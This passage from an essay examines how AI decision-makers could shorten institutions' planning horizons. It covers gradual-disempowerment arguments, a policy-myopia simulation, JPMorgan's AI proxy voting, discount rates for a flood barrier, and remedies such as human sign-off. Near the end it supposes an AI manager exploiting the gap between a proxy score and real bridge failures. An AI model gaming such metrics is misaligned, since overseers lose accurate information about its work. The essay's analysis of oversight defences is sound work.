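These conditions make the study weak evidence about institutions. The participants were consumers making small choices, whereas a finance director usually reads an AI system's plan long after the system has finished, and with dates in it. The effect also did not always favour the short run. When participants chose between benefit programmes, those who waited for a computer preferred smaller weekly payments for 15 weeks to larger ones for nine. Li and colleagues also found that borrowers on LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select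 loans, took shorter car loans than the industry average, but people who use such websites may differ from other borrowers in many ways. An institution that wants to guard against the effect can put calendar dates in its plans with almost no effort.

### Whether institutions would keep serving people

A city that neglects its bridges for any of these reasons may still want to serve its residents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing people could weaken that aim too. It notes that American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy and that workers receive about 60% of its income. Firms and governments therefore depend on people, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody votes or protests.

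If AI does most of the work, firms and governments will depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to hand over more decisions, because those that insist on close human oversight will be slower. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies will have little incentive to give its citizens a say. The companies can then spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, and the researchers think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

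A government's sources of revenue can affect how far ahead it plans. A government that relies on income tax has a selfish reason to fund schools, because today's six-year-olds will be taxpayers in twenty years. If it comes to rely on taxing data centres instead, it loses that reason, even if its officials are no more impatient than before.

Critics doubt that the process would go so far. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that Kulveit and colleagues give no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and it expects widespread ownership and lasting checks and balances. The collusion objection does not apply, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the drift to happen without any coordination. Widespread ownership would be a better answer, but only if it comes about.

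*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may vanish but notes that people will still own the machines and can tax whatever they don't own. If AI systems do what their owners want, a small number of owners and officials will likely hold most of the power. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The essay also suggests how everyone might lose power even if AI behaves well. People who profit from handing over control might come to say that they don't care about anything 20 years away, because that justifies what they are doing.

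Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People organise, strike and change governments when they feel threatened, and Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious conflict well before the slow decline is complete. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect economic pressure to wear it down. Some historical evidence supports Jedlička, but most of it comes from periods when workers could still stop production by striking.

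The milder version, in which power concentrates, is more plausible and would still be bad for infrastructure such as bridges. Owners who don't need the workers who cross a bridge have less reason to pay for its upkeep.

### A simulation of "policy myopia"

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put dates on this decline. "Policy myopia" here means attending to visible crises and neglecting hidden risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems built to capture attention will make crises look more urgent, so governments will hand more decisions to AI in order to respond quickly. Officials will then lose the ability to question those decisions. The simulation follows that ability, C, from year to year:

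next year's C = C × (1 − δD − α)

Here D is the share of decisions that AI makes, and δ is the yearly loss from delegating, set at 8%. The last term, α, is the loss from disuse, set at 9%, and applies only in years when officials don't use their skills. With full delegation and complete disuse, C falls 17% a year, leaving about 6% of the original ability after 15 years. Sahoo places the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with the standard settings and at 8 to 50 years across all the settings tried.

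Every setting leads to decline because the equation contains only losses, with no term for hiring, training or learning from a scandal. Sahoo presents this consistent decline as a sign of robustness, but it follows from the form of the equation. If training restored 5% of the original ability each year, C would settle at about 29% even with the full 17% loss. If AI made half the decisions and officials kept in practice, the loss would be only 4%, and the same training would fully maintain their ability. The simulation can't show whether governments would pay for this training, which is the useful question.

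As a historical check, Sahoo also reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Even correct figures would mostly reflect politics before AI had any role in the budget.

### AI and share voting

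JPMorgan's asset management arm is one of the clearest cases of a large institution changing how it uses AI in decisions with delayed effects. Big investors vote on executive pay, mergers and directors at thousands of companies a year, and many have relied on proxy advisers, which recommend how to vote. Adams's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* reports that JPMorgan stopped using outside advisers to analyse votes at American companies from the 2026 season. An in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ now gathers and analyses data from about 3,000 annual meetings. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* notes that President Trump had ordered closer oversight of the two largest advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, a month earlier.

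The AI replaced the advisers' research, but people still decide how to vote. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) assign responsibility to named administrators, who work with portfolio managers and can refer difficult cases to a committee of senior staff. Staff who depart from a standing rule must record why. Each portfolio team may also vote differently from the others, which gives some protection against all of them making the same mistake.

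Proxy advisers offered little variety even before AI arrived. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, a director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called them a "small oligopoly" whose recommendations can become rules for the whole industry. In-house systems could bring more variety, although Fortune (2026) suggests that JPMorgan may be making itself a new gatekeeper. Even if every investor builds its own system, those systems may still give similar advice. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave an AI model ISS's guidelines, and it matched ISS's recommendations on 75% of shareholder proposals.

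Few results are known so far. *Staying Alive* (Carter and Carlock, 2026) compares votes at large American companies in the first half of 2026 with those of the year before. Pay packages that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, up from 26. For shareholder proposals on governance, the same gap shrank from 35 points to 23. Votes therefore still tracked the advisers' recommendations closely in some areas, perhaps because ISS had moved towards what investors already thought. These figures cover all investors and don't show whether Proxy IQ changed JPMorgan's votes. Any effect on the companies will take longer to appear.

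*The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a short-run score might do here. The researchers trained a model to predict how a company's share price would move, relative to the market, over the three days around a shareholder vote. The model predicts the movement if a proposal passes and if it fails, then recommends the outcome with the higher predicted price. The researchers concentrated on close votes because investors have usually priced in a lopsided result, and a proposal that narrowly passes is much like one that narrowly fails.

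When the vote's outcome matched the system's recommendation, the three-day return was about one percentage point higher. Following ISS or Glass Lewis brought no significant gain. Companies whose votes matched the system's recommendation also had faster growth in sales, profit margins and output per worker a year later, so using a three-day score did not simply raise short-term returns by hurting the next year's results. Among the closest votes with the largest predicted effects, the gap in returns reached 13 percentage points after 180 trading days. That is surprisingly large for a single vote and comes from a narrow selection of cases.

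One year is still too short to detect a company that has cut its research or let its equipment wear out. A share price also leaves out harm to people who own no shares, and the system was somewhat more sceptical of environmental and social proposals than of others.

### One flood barrier at different official discount rates

Governments already tell officials how much weight to give the future, but the discount rates they set differ. The British Treasury's standard rate is 3.5%. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the White House budget office to restore its 2003 guidance on appraising regulations, which calls for results at both 3% and 7%. The 2023 version that this guidance replaced used 2%.

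Suppose a flood barrier costs $100 million and prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year for 100 years.

| Discount rate | Value of the protection today | Value minus cost | Share of value from after year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (US guidance of 2023) | $215 million | +$115 million | 48% |
| 3% (US, lower rate) | $158 million | +$58 million | 38% |
| 3.5% (UK, standard rate) | $138 million | +$38 million | 33% |
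| 7% (US, higher rate) | $71 million | −$29 million | 13% |

The barrier is a good investment at the British rate but not at the higher American rate. British guidance has traditionally set lower rates for effects more than 30 years away, but applying them here would add only about $6 million. American agencies appraise federal water projects at a separate rate linked to government bond yields, so the 7% row illustrates the guidance for regulations and isn't a prediction of what the US government would build.

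The 7% rate reflects what private investment earns before tax, so an official who applies it is not necessarily impatient. The break-even rate of just under 5% falls among the rates that AI models use when they aren't given one, so the choice of model could also decide whether the barrier is built.

The forecast matters as much as the discount rate. If an AI system underestimates the yearly damage by half, the barrier's value at a 3.5% rate falls to $69 million, about what it would be with a correct forecast and a 7% rate.

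### Remedies and their evidence

The easiest remedy is to state the discount rate in the AI system's instructions. Almost all the models tested applied a stated rate accurately in simple choices, but the evidence that they do so over long series of decisions is much weaker. Stating a rate also does not correct a bad damage forecast.

A city that states the discount rate its AI system must use also settles who chooses that rate. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI representatives that copy what people would choose from those that act in people's best interests, even against their immediate preferences. A city that lets its AI system pick the rate has unintentionally appointed the second kind. If it publishes a rate instead, residents can at least argue about it.

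A longer evaluation window counts later losses only if it is long enough to include them. For the company that cut its customer service, extending the window from 90 days to two years would still have favoured the cut, and only a longer window would have exposed the loss. Longer windows also produce fewer results to learn from, and leave more time for luck or a change of policy to make them harder to interpret. They work best where harm appears within a few years.

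Deferred scoring holds back part of the reward until the outcome is known, and it suits ten-year risks better than fifty-year ones. Since an AI system draws no salary, the city would withhold money from the supplier. Suppose the city holds back $200,000 until an inspection in ten years. A supplier that discounts at 10% a year values that payment at about $77,000 today, which might be enough to influence how it trains the system. If the inspection is fifty years away, the payment is worth about $1,700 today and the supplier can ignore it. The supplier may also have closed by then, and the model will almost certainly be out of service.

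When consequences take longer to appear, institutions need early indicators tested against late outcomes. In *The Surrogate Index*, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) showed how to combine several short-run measures into a forecast of a long-run effect. They tried the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. Employment data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over all nine years.

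A plausible indicator can also be dangerously misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A large trial later found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo, because the drugs harmed them in another way while suppressing the irregular heartbeats.

An AI manager could exploit a similar gap. A city could score its manager on how deeply salt has penetrated the concrete, but it should keep checking that measure against actual deck failures. It should also run some inspections that the manager can't see or influence. Even then, a test on past decisions may not cover a strategy that no human manager has tried.

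Human sign-off is the usual proposal for irreversible decisions. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, list it among possible defences against losing control to AI decision-makers, along with audits, whistleblower protection and powers to remove a harmful system. They offer these as examples and make no claim about how well they work. JPMorgan's rules show that a large institution can run a sign-off system, but not that it leads to better long-run decisions.

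Human sign-off is useful only if reviewers have time and know the subject. If an AI manager makes 5,000 decisions a year and a city's engineers can properly examine only 200, the city should reserve their reviews for decisions such as demolishing a bridge or selling the land for a reservoir. It also has to keep training engineers, or within a decade or so its reviewers will know too little for their approval to mean much.

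Neglect is harder to catch this way because it rarely involves one irreversible choice. Putting off sealing the deck for a year does little harm and is easy to reverse, so no single deferral would go to a reviewer, but twenty in a row can destroy the deck. The rule therefore needs a second trigger. For example, it could require an engineer's approval whenever the manager defers the same repair for a third time or the total backlog passes a fixed sum.
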